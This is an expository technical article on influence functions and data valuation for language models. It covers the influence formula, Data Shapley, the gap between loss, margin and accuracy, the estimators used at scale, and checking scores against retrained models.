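# Do influence-based data values measure capability gains or distribution shift?

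## Influence scores, data value and what counts as a capability gain

An influence score estimates how a model's performance on a chosen target set would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more in training. The score is positive if the example helps and negative if it hurts. The target set can be a single test question or a whole benchmark. Researchers use influence scores to trace an output back to the data behind it, choose which data to train on, and decide how to credit or pay the people who supplied it.

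Influence functions come from robust statistics and date from the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled them up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula alone does not justify reading a ranking by influence score as a list of what the model learned most from, and its derivation shows why.

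### The formula

A model's loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the model, to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which describe how those rates change as the parameters move. These second derivatives measure the curvature of the loss. The weaker the curvature, the further the parameters can move before the average training loss gets much worse.

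Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$, and $\bar{L}(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and fit again:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \bigl[\,\bar{L}(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\,\bigr]$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the term that $z$ already has in the average, so the same expression covers removal. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

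$$\nabla \bar{L}(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This must stay true as $\epsilon$ grows from zero. The extra weight adds the gradient of $z$, written $g_z$, and the movement of the parameters adds the Hessian $H$ times that movement. The two have to cancel, which fixes how the parameters move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + g_z = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z$$

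In words, the parameters move so as to lower the loss on $z$, and they move furthest in directions where the other training examples put up little resistance. To find what this does to the target, multiply by the gradient of the target loss, $g_{\text{target}}$. The result is negative when extra weight on $z$ lowers the target loss, so flipping the sign makes helpful examples positive:

$$s(z) = g_{\text{target}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

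Removing $z$ then changes the target loss by about $s(z)/n$. If the score is positive, the loss goes up.

A model with one parameter shows the arithmetic. Let the training data be 100 numbers with an average of 3, and let the loss on a number $z$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$. Training puts $\theta$ at 3, and the Hessian is 1. Suppose the target is 5 and one of the training numbers is 6. The training number's gradient is −3, the target gradient is −2, and the score is their product, 6. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will raise the target loss by 0.06. Refitting without it moves the average to about 2.97 and raises the loss by 0.061. If the target is 1 instead of 5, the score becomes −6, even though the training number and the fitted model are the same. The score depends on both the example and the target, so changing the target can change its sign.

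The Hessian affects how influence scores rank training examples, as well as the size of the scores. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the influence of each training image on a test image of a 7. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With the full formula, many of the 7s scored as harmful.

Conventions differ between papers, so anyone who receives a finished ranking should check which ones it uses. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so a helpful example has a negative score in their formula for the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the score with the sign used here, but then rescales the gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones do not dominate. Dropping the constant $1/n$ does not change a ranking, but rescaling the gradients can, and the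 rescaled score no longer predicts a change in loss.

### How a score becomes a data value

The leave-one-out effect, which $s(z)/n$ approximates, is the change in a target quantity from retraining the model without one example. Measuring it directly takes one retraining per example, which is infeasible for a large language model.

Leave-one-out is also the simplest way to put a value on data. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, start from it and propose an alternative, Data Shapley, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit. An example's Data Shapley value is its average contribution to performance when it joins subsets of the other training data, with every subset size counting equally:

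$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the training set and $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on subset $S$. The rule is appealing because it is fair. For instance, two examples that would contribute equally to every subset receive equal values.

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out that most valuation methods add up the changes in performance from adding an example to different subsets of the training data, and differ in how they weight those subsets. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the full training set minus one example. Influence scores estimate leave-one-out, so they are also called "data values". Choe and colleagues want such numbers because there is no agreed way to credit or compensate the people whose writing goes into language models.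 *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies the idea to whole data sources, averaging the influence of a source's documents to help judge what the source is worth.

Ghorbani and Zou state that a data value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the training data, so it is not a property of the data alone. They valued patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting disease, and the Nottingham centre's records had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. They hypothesised that this was because Nottingham's patient population was different. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. Nottingham's records could therefore be accurate and still make this model perform worse on this test.

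### Capability gains and two false readings

A capability gain is an improvement that persists on new items, in changed formats and on other tasks that need the same skill. For example, someone who practised driving in one town has learned to drive if they can also manage unfamiliar streets, at night, in a borrowed car. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents, is designed around this requirement. Each group has five training tasks and five held-out test tasks in one business setting, and the test tasks combine rules that appeared separately in training. If the training tasks demonstrated the whole test procedure, a better score might mean only that the agent had reused a template.

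An estimation artefact is a positive or negative score that retraining does not confirm. Suppose a football club's statistician estimates that a midfielder adds six points a season. If the club sells him, keeps everyone else and still earns the same number of points, the estimate was wrong. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* may contain an example from machine learning. In several domains, sources with higher influence scores tended to have lower measured utility. The experiments were preliminary and used extremely small training sets, and the paper suggests that errors in the Hessian may be the cause.

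A distribution-match gain is a real rise in benchmark accuracy that comes from resembling the benchmark and does not carry over to other tests of the same skill. The same thing can happen with school tests. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on the state's own test but slipped slightly on the national one, although the two tests were meant to measure similar things. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) attributes the example to the Harvard researcher Daniel Koretz, who called the state gains "bogus". Education researchers call this test score inflation, which *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* defines as gains on high-stakes exams that outpace those on low-stakes ones.

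Retraining exposes an estimation artefact, because the predicted improvement fails to appear, but it can't expose a distribution-match gain, because the retrained model does score higher, as Kentucky's pupils did. Only a different test can show what that gain consists of. The extreme case of distribution match is overlap between training and test items. Reused or closely paraphrased problems make it hard to tell a capability gain from memorisation, so *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items.

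The choice is usually less stark than Kentucky makes it look. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a much larger comparison covering 2009 to 2024, estimates that two-year trends on state tests and on the national test correlate at between 0.74 and 0.83. So where pupils gained more on one test, they generally gained more on the other. The state trends were still higher, by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. That gap may come partly from teaching to the test and partly from real differences in what the tests cover.

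Training data can work the same way. A page of worked physics problems might teach a model some physics and also the phrasing of a physics exam. If a selected training set raises accuracy by four points on a benchmark and by three on fresh questions in another format, most of the gain has carried over. It would be a mistake to call that gain either "real" or "fake", and more useful to ask how much of it carries over.

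### Four inferences from a high score

Getting from "this example scores high" to "this example builds capability" takes four inferences:

1. The score predicts what retraining would show.
2. The scores still hold when someone chooses many examples together.
3. The quantity that the score predicts, usually loss, moves accuracy.
4. Accuracy on the target reflects the skill.

Early tests suggested that influence scores could predict the effects of retraining. Koh and Liang removed single images from a training set of handwritten digits, retrained a simple classifier, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. For a small neural network, the correlation between the two was 0.86, even though training had not converged. But the derivation assumes that there is one best setting of the parameters and that training has reached it. Grosse and colleagues explain that modern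 networks violate both assumptions, because many settings fit the data equally well and developers usually stop training early. They adopt a reinterpretation in which influence scores describe what would happen if the parameters shifted but stayed close to their present values, which may differ from the result of retraining from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the original form of the method performs poorly in practice. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also found poor results in most of the settings they tried, and attributed this partly to the approximations that models of this size require.

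Selecting many examples together is a separate problem, and it would remain even if every individual score were exact. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a test draws equally on three kinds of data, A, B and C. Two contributors each hold both A and B, and a third holds C. Data Shapley values all three at one third, but the two duplicates together reach an accuracy of 2/3, while either of them with the third contributor reaches 1. Leave-one-out does no better. Removing either duplicate leaves accuracy unchanged, so both get a value of zero, but removing both lowers accuracy from 1 to 1/3.

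Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, without some assumption about how the examples combine, Data Shapley values alone are no better than guessing for comparing two training sets. The result extends to leave-one-out values, but it is a worst case. They also show that picking the highest-valued examples is optimal when a dataset mixes clean examples with plainly bad ones and swapping a bad one for a clean one never reduces performance.

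Loss can also change without a change in accuracy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right answer to a multiple-choice question and 0.45 to a wrong one. New training data raise the right answer to 0.35 and leave the wrong one at 0.45. The loss falls from 1.20 to 1.05, but the model still gets the question wrong, because its answer changes only when the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong one. Li and colleagues criticize the definition of influence functions more broadly, because it relies on changes in parameters, which do not necessarily correlate with changes in what a language model does.

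Higher accuracy on a question doesn't necessarily mean the model has gained a skill. The formula multiplies gradients, so anything the example and the target have in common can contribute to the product. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and looked up the ten most influential sentences for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. Only 19% of those sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, here the city and the country, while 66% mentioned just one. A sentence that mentions only Paris may help by making "Paris" a likelier answer, which would raise accuracy on this question without teaching the model that Paris is the capital of France.

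*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting data by word frequencies alone, without influence scores, can raise benchmark accuracy. The researchers ranked web documents by how much each one brought the word frequencies of the training data closer to those of seven benchmarks. They kept between 20% and 100% of the ranking and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. On one of their two source corpora, accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose each time they tightened the filter, by about 14 percentage points per bit of improvement in the word-frequency match. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Those four share about as much vocabulary with the seven as the seven share with one another, so unfamiliar wording doesn't obviously explain the difference. The flat average shows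 that the gain was specific to the target benchmarks, but the four weren't designed to require the same skills, so the models may also have improved at some narrower skill that only the seven use.

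## Choosing what the score predicts: loss, margin or accuracy

Every influence score predicts a change in one chosen quantity, whose gradient enters the formula as $g_{\text{target}}$. Someone selecting data to do well on a benchmark would like that quantity to be accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't work in the formula, so researchers substitute a smoother quantity. Two reasonable substitutes can rank the same training examples differently.

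### Why accuracy gives no usable gradient

Many multiple-choice benchmarks infer the model's answer from the probabilities it gives the options, without having it write one. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common procedure. The evaluation software computes the probability that the model gives each option's text as a continuation of the question, then adjusts for the option's length. The option with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice, and the question scores 1 if that choice is correct and 0 if not.

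A tiny change in the parameters shifts all of these probabilities a little, but it almost never changes which option comes first. The question's score stays constant until the parameters move far enough for two options to swap places, and then it jumps. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Averaging over a thousand questions adds more jumps, but the slope between them is still zero. With a target gradient of zero, the formula gives every training example a score of zero.

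*Datamodels* (2022) argues against right-or-wrong scores even for methods that need no gradients. It trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of their training data, then fitted a linear function to predict a model's output from which images were in its subset. A right-or-wrong output would have hidden how confident each model was, and ordinary linear regression fits such binary outcomes poorly.

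### Loss, log-odds and margin

The usual substitute is the loss on the correct answer, also called cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ when that answer has a probability of $p$. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use the log-odds instead:

$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

As a function of $f$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the same as in logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already have good leave-one-out estimates. TRAK approximates a neural network by such a classifier and uses the approximation to score the training data. The log-odds also keep changing when the loss has almost stopped changing. As $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss falls by about 0.1 and the log-odds rise by 2.4.

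For a single question, loss and log-odds rank the training examples identically. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla f$$

and the factor $1-p$ is the same for every training example. The rankings can part once someone averages over a benchmark, because the loss multiplies each question's contribution by its own $1-p$. A question with $p = 0.01$ then counts about ten times as much as one with $p = 0.9$. A ranking based on average loss therefore leans towards the questions that the model finds hardest, including some that it has no prospect of getting right.

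Neither the loss nor the log-odds of the correct answer determines whether the model answers correctly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question whose correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has all of it. The loss is 0.92 and the log-odds are −0.41 in both cases.

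The margin does separate the two cases. It is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, so it is 0.69 when the model is right here and −0.41 when it is wrong. *Datamodels* uses this quantity as its output. The log-odds compare the correct answer with all the alternatives combined, and the margin compares it with the strongest alone. With $K$ options that share all the probability, the combined total is at most $K-1$ times the strongest, so

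$$\text{margin} - \log(K-1) \;\le\; f \;\le\; \text{margin}$$

The log-odds and the margin are equal with two options, but with four they can differ by as much as 1.1 and have opposite signs.

The margin also has to use the same length adjustment as the benchmark. Suppose the correct option has 30 characters and a log-probability of −12, and a wrong option has 10 characters and a log-probability of −6. The raw margin is −6, which suggests the model is far from the correct answer. Per character, the correct option has −0.4 and the wrong one −0.6, so a benchmark that divides by character count marks the answer correct, with a margin of 0.2.

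### When right and wrong answers become likelier together

A language model spreads its probability over everything that might follow a question, and the listed options usually get only a small part of it. Suppose the correct option on a science question is "It sinks because it is denser than water" and the strongest wrong option is "It floats because it is denser than water". Training on old exam papers makes sentences like these more likely in general. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.020 to 0.040 and that of the wrong one from 0.025 to 0.050, the loss on the correct option falls from 3.91 to 3.22. The margin, which is the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the wrong one, stays at −0.22, and the model still picks the wrong answer.

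The log-odds don't solve this problem when $p$ is calculated over everything the model might write. In the same example, they rise from −3.89 to −3.18. The increase shared by all the options cancels only if $p$ is recalculated over the listed options alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues tracked the probabilities that five families of models put on right and wrong answers, and found that on several benchmarks both generally rose as training compute increased. But at a given probability for the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones still varied by several orders of magnitude. The study compared models trained with different amounts of compute, so it doesn't show that text in a benchmark's style causes the shared rise.

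The influence contrast removes the shared part. Write $I(z,\text{correct})$ for the influence of training example $z$ on the log-probability of the correct answer, and $I(z,\text{wrong})$ for its influence on that of a wrong answer. The contrast is

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,\text{correct}) - I(z,\text{wrong})$$

Because the formula is linear in the target gradient, subtracting a training example's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the correct answer gives its influence on the difference between the two. This contrast is the influence on the margin when the wrong answer is the strongest of the wrong ones. Suppose an old exam paper has an influence of 0.9 on both answers, while a paragraph explaining density has an influence of 0.3 on the correct answer and −0.1 on the wrong one. The exam paper ranks first by influence on the correct answer alone, with three times the paragraph's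 value, but its contrast is 0 and the paragraph's is 0.4.

The shared part cancels exactly only when the scores are unscaled. Rescaling each target gradient to unit length first, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, puts the two scores on different scales, so some of the shared part can remain after subtraction. The strongest wrong answer can also change during training, so an example that makes one wrong option less likely may leave another ranked first.

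The contrast between correct and incorrect answers isn't always necessary. In Sindlinger and colleagues' controlled ablation, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave results fairly similar to ranking by the contrast for facts and for two of four grammatical patterns. They needed the contrast for reflexive pronouns, where "the boy hurt himself" competes with "the boy hurt herself". The contrast also requires a known wrong answer, which multiple-choice benchmarks supply but open questions don't.

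Lowering the probability a model gives to wrong answers may also be an effective way to raise its accuracy. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one copy of the language model Mistral-7B on science questions paired with correct answers and another on questions paired with incorrect answers. They then chose the option whose probability under the first copy was highest relative to its probability under the second. Accuracy rose sharply at one stage of training, and during that stage the incorrect examples affected it more than the correct ones did. A score based only on the loss on the correct answer could easily miss data that help in this way.

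### When a better margin becomes a correct answer

Even a score that predicts margins perfectly can fail to predict accuracy. If five questions have margins of −2.0, −0.3, −0.05, 0.4 and 3.0, two are above zero, so accuracy is 2/5. We can now compare two changes in the training data.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −2.0 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 3.0 | – | 2/5 |
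| Add 0.1 to every item | −1.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3/5 |
| Add 1.0 to items 1 and 5 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 2/5 |

Adding 1.0 to the margins of items 1 and 5 raises the mean margin four times as much as adding 0.1 to every item, but it produces no new correct answers. Item 1's margin is still below zero after the increase, and item 5 was already correct. Average loss would be misleading in the same way. If each question has two options whose probabilities sum to 1, adding 0.1 to every margin lowers the average loss by about 0.05, while adding 1.0 to the margins of items 1 and 5 lowers it by about 0.17.

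The general rule follows from counting the items that cross zero. If every margin rises by a small amount $\delta$, the new correct answers are those whose margins lay between $-\delta$ and 0. Let $\rho(m)$ be the density of margins at $m$, meaning the share of items per unit of margin around that value. Then

$$\text{accuracy gain} = \int_{-\delta}^{0}\rho(m)\,dm \;\approx\; \delta\,\rho(0)$$

Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have margins between −0.1 and 0.1. The density near zero is 0.06/0.2, or 0.3, so raising every margin by 0.05 should add about 1.5 percentage points to accuracy. If only 10 questions lie in that range, the same increase adds 0.25 points. This approximation needs many questions. If a benchmark has only five, and the wrong answer closest to zero has a margin of −0.05, raising every margin by 0.04 would not change accuracy.

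Real training data don't raise every margin equally. To first order, the accuracy gain is then $\rho(0)$ times the average shift among questions with margins near zero, and shifts on other questions don't affect it. A high score therefore means more correct answers only under two conditions. First, the training example has to raise the correct answer by more than it raises the strongest wrong one, or the margin won't improve. Second, it has to move more narrowly wrong questions above zero than narrowly correct ones below it.

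The score can account for this by using a smoothed step as its target, such as $1/(1+e^{-m/\tau})$ for a margin $m$. This function is steepest at zero, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight there. With $\tau = 0.2$, the predicted gain from the slopes is 0.05 for adding 0.1 to all five items and almost nothing for adding 1.0 to the two extreme ones, which is the right order. However, a few borderline questions now determine the whole ranking, so noise in their margins matters more.

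Good margin predictions can forecast which answers will change. For each of 300 test images, *Datamodels* used predicted margins to find a small set of training images whose removal should make the classifier get the test image wrong. Retraining without that set produced the predicted error for more than 90% of the test images. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough. But the margin predictions came from fitting the outputs of 300,000 trained models, so the result supports using predicted margins to forecast answer changes but doesn't show how well influence scores predict margins.

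### Predicting accuracy from likelihood

The gap between likelihood and accuracy first drew attention in work on scaling, where developers wanted to forecast what a larger model could do. Loss on ordinary text falls predictably with more compute, but accuracy on a particular benchmark often doesn't rise predictably. To find where the predictability is lost, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a model's score on each question followed its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

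Most of the damage in this example therefore occurred when the wrong options entered the calculation, before the step function. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a smooth measure of squared error over the options, didn't undo it. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that shifts in probability among wrong options don't average out over a benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer.

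*DataDecide* (2025) tested which measurement on small models best predicts the training corpus that will give a larger model the highest accuracy. For most small model sizes, the probability of the correct option and the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, each did at least as well as any other measure. Once the small models' compute was within a factor of ten of the larger model's, accuracy and margin tended to predict better than both.

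This is evidence for loss as a target, at least for weak models. A small model may not yet separate right from wrong answers, so its accuracy and margins carry little information, but a corpus that raises the probability of all the answers may still be the one from which a larger model learns to separate them. This advantage is limited to probabilities measured on the benchmark's own answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which ranks the same 25 corpora, notes that loss on generic text correlates poorly with benchmark performance.

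Likelihood and accuracy can lead to opposite conclusions even when both are predictable. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) studies how much language models gain from looking up documents while answering. The same kind of formula fitted likelihood and accuracy almost equally well, with average errors of 6.29% and 6.30%, after the researchers left out benchmarks without stable fits for accuracy. Looking up documents raised the likelihood of the correct answer most in smaller models with less training, but raised its score relative to competing answers most in larger models with more training. This reversal between the two measures appeared on five of the six benchmarks that had both.

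### Scoring reasoning data on right and wrong completions

Long worked solutions have no list of wrong options, so a contrast needs another source of wrong answers. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, used the model's own. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a curated set of worked mathematics solutions, and tested it before and after on the benchmark MATH500. They then grouped the questions that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. For each question in either group, they computed the influence of every LIMO example on the loss of the fine-tuned model's solution. An example could score high for supporting the new correct solutions, the new incorrect ones, or both.

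They then removed examples in three ways and fine-tuned again. One version dropped the 20% that contributed least to the correct solutions. Another dropped the 10% that contributed most to the incorrect solutions. The combined version dropped the 10% that met both criteria. The table gives percent accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks that were not used in the scoring.

| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
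|---|---|---|---|
| All of LIMO | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Random 10% removed | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Least support for correct solutions removed | 79.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Most support for incorrect solutions removed | 78.8 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Combined | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |

The combined version did best in every column, but it beat random removal by more than a point only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The single criteria were no better than random removal overall. This pattern fits the case for a contrast. An example that merely makes worked solutions more likely should support correct and incorrect ones alike, so the combined rule would keep it and remove only examples that favour incorrect ones. But the evidence is thin because Humane and colleagues trained one model per setting, so some of these differences could be retraining noise.

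The combined rule is also coarser than the influence contrast, since it compares correct solutions to some questions with incorrect solutions to others. Every question in the two groups had a right solution and a wrong one, from before and after fine-tuning, so the researchers could have made a closer comparison by subtracting the influence on one from the influence on the other. The scores also depend on the model that produced them. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the sets chosen with Llama, no selection method was consistently best, and on GSM8K every version scored between 95.7% and 95.8%.

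### How the metric reorders data values

The scores discussed so far approximate the effect of retraining, but changing the metric can also reorder data values that come from actual retraining. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) showed this for semivalues, the family of data values that includes Data Shapley and leave-one-out. The utility is the performance metric that defines a contribution. Tamine and colleagues valued 100 training examples from each of eight public datasets, using logistic regression and 50 test examples. They kept the learning algorithm, the test set and the random order of the examples fixed, so that only the metric changed.

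They compared rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of examples the same way and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. One comparison was between rankings based on accuracy and rankings based on the F1-score, which balances missed positives against false alarms. For Data Shapley, the correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset and −0.47 on a credit dataset, so agreement on one dataset did not imply agreement on another.

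Even on the breast cancer data, the Data Shapley rankings based on accuracy and on loss had a correlation of −0.59, which means that they put about four pairs of examples in five in opposite orders. The correlation was negative on four of the eight datasets and at most 0.67. Tamine and colleagues adjusted each classifier's cutoff so that a fixed share of its predictions would be positive, which allowed such disagreement. A training example that raised every predicted probability without changing their order would change the loss but not the accuracy, much as text in a benchmark's style can raise the probability of every option together. With only 50 test examples, accuracy also moves in steps of two percentage points, so the disagreement may be smaller on a larger test.

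Tamine and colleagues found that another semivalue, Data Banzhaf, was steadier. It gives most of its weight to medium-sized subsets, and its accuracy and F1 rankings had correlations of at least 0.75 on seven of the eight datasets. But the correlations between its loss and accuracy rankings ranged from −0.53 to 0.38. Tamine and colleagues' robustness measure excludes loss because it covers metrics that depend only on how many predictions are positive and how many of those are correct. Someone with only loss-based values can't use it to check whether accuracy would give the same order, and would have to compute the accuracy-based values too.

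## Checking the scores against retrained models

A ranking labelled "influence" can come from several formulas, each of which drops a different part of $g_{\text{target}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$. Knowing which part is missing helps a reader decide how thoroughly to check the ranking by retraining.

### What each estimator leaves out

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so nobody can store it for a large language model. The estimators differ mainly in what they use instead.

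| Estimator | Substitute for the Hessian | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | Curvature and earlier training |
| TracIn | None, but sums over checkpoints | Curvature and the effect of one step on later steps |
| LESS | Adam's step sizes, averaged over checkpoints | Curvature and the frozen parameters |
| TRAK, LoGra | Curvature in a small projected space | Everything outside that space |
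| TrackStar | Averaged gradient products in a projected space | As above, and the difference between those products and curvature |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Approximate curvature within each layer | Interactions between layers |

Gradient similarity is the dot product of the training and target gradients, usually after rescaling them to unit length. It ignores curvature, which can reverse a score's sign. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with a training gradient of (2, 1) and a target gradient of (2, −1). The dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, so the training example looks helpful. If the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, the full formula gives 4/4 − 1/0.5 = −1, and the training example looks harmful. The sign changes because the full formula gives more weight to the second parameter, which is easier to move.

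TracIn estimates influence by following the training run. One step of gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_z$, which lowers the target loss by about $\eta\, g_{\text{target}}^{\top} g_z$. TracIn adds up these products over the steps that used $z$, or in practice over a few saved checkpoints. But it omits how a change at one step affects the steps after it. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) shows that the omitted term contains the Hessian at every step, so following the training run still requires curvature to account for this effect.

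LESS adapts the same idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller dataset. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so each gradient has far fewer entries. It also accounts for Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. LESS compares Adam's step for the training example with the target gradient and averages the result over checkpoints. Choe and colleagues point out that the method applies only to fine-tuning, so it can't score the data used in the original training.

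TRAK and LoGra make the problem smaller. They multiply each gradient by a matrix $P$ that turns billions of numbers into a few thousand, and apply the influence formula to the result:

$$s(z) \approx (Pg_{\text{target}})^{\top}(PHP^{\top})^{-1}(Pg_z)$$

Choe and colleagues' LoGra projects each layer's inputs and error signals before multiplying them to form a gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions, this shrinks the projection matrix $P$ from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte. TrackStar also works in a projected space, but it estimates curvature by averaging products of the gradients themselves and gives less weight to the directions that dominate the target gradients.

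K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately. A layer's gradient is the product of its inputs and the error signals at its outputs, and K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. In GPT-2 small, a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its exact curvature table would have 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC needs only two tables totaling 10 million entries. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the curvature estimate in each direction.

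That correction made little difference in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, where K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had correlations of at least 0.97. The method of applying the curvature mattered more. Rankings made with a shortcut proposed by Grosse and colleagues, which compresses the target gradients and scores them in batches, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the alternatives. This comparison used just 16 target pairs per grammatical pattern, but it suggests that two rankings with the same label can differ considerably.

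### Why retraining can contradict the formula

Even an exact Hessian would cause trouble, because the formula divides by curvature and neural networks have almost none in most directions. A curvature of 0.001 multiplies that direction's contribution by 1,000. A curvature of exactly zero makes the Hessian singular, so it has no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to every curvature. Damping of 0.1 would reduce the multiplier from 1,000 to about 10.

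If training stops before it reaches a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions. In an image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the damping was around 0.0001. Damping that small leaves the curvature negative, so dividing by it reverses the sign of that direction's contribution. K-FAC avoids negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the related Fisher information matrix. But Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard repairs also move the score away from the leave-one-out effect.

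Schioppa and colleagues also tested how long influence predictions stay accurate. For each of 32 training examples, they started from a saved model, slightly reduced the example's weight, and continued training with the data in the same order. After each step, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. For the language model BERT, the correlation was high for a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the image classifier, it started lower and also declined. The altered and unaltered runs diverged exponentially, so a linear prediction from their common starting point soon became inaccurate.

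They concluded that influence scores can predict the result of a little more training, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them. Koh and Liang's good result for a small neural network is consistent with this, because after removing an image they continued training from the existing parameters instead of restarting from random ones. However, someone selecting training data usually wants to know the outcome of a full training run. That run will have its own random seed, which can easily change the output more than one example does.

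### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) makes the effect of the data easier to detect by changing many examples at once. For one target question, the procedure is:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, typically half of the whole.
2. Retrain the model on each subset with several random seeds, and average its output on the question over the seeds.
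3. Add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. This sum is the prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat this for other questions and average the correlations.

Suppose four subsets have summed scores of 7, 3, 2 and −2, and the models retrained on them have margins of 1.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two subsets, so the Spearman correlation is 0.8. The output in step 2 has to be the quantity of interest, whether that is loss or margin.

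In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on 300 subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 40 seeds per subset, for a total of 12,000 runs. The need for so many runs confines LDS to small models, so an estimator's published score may be a poor guide to how well it works on much larger ones.

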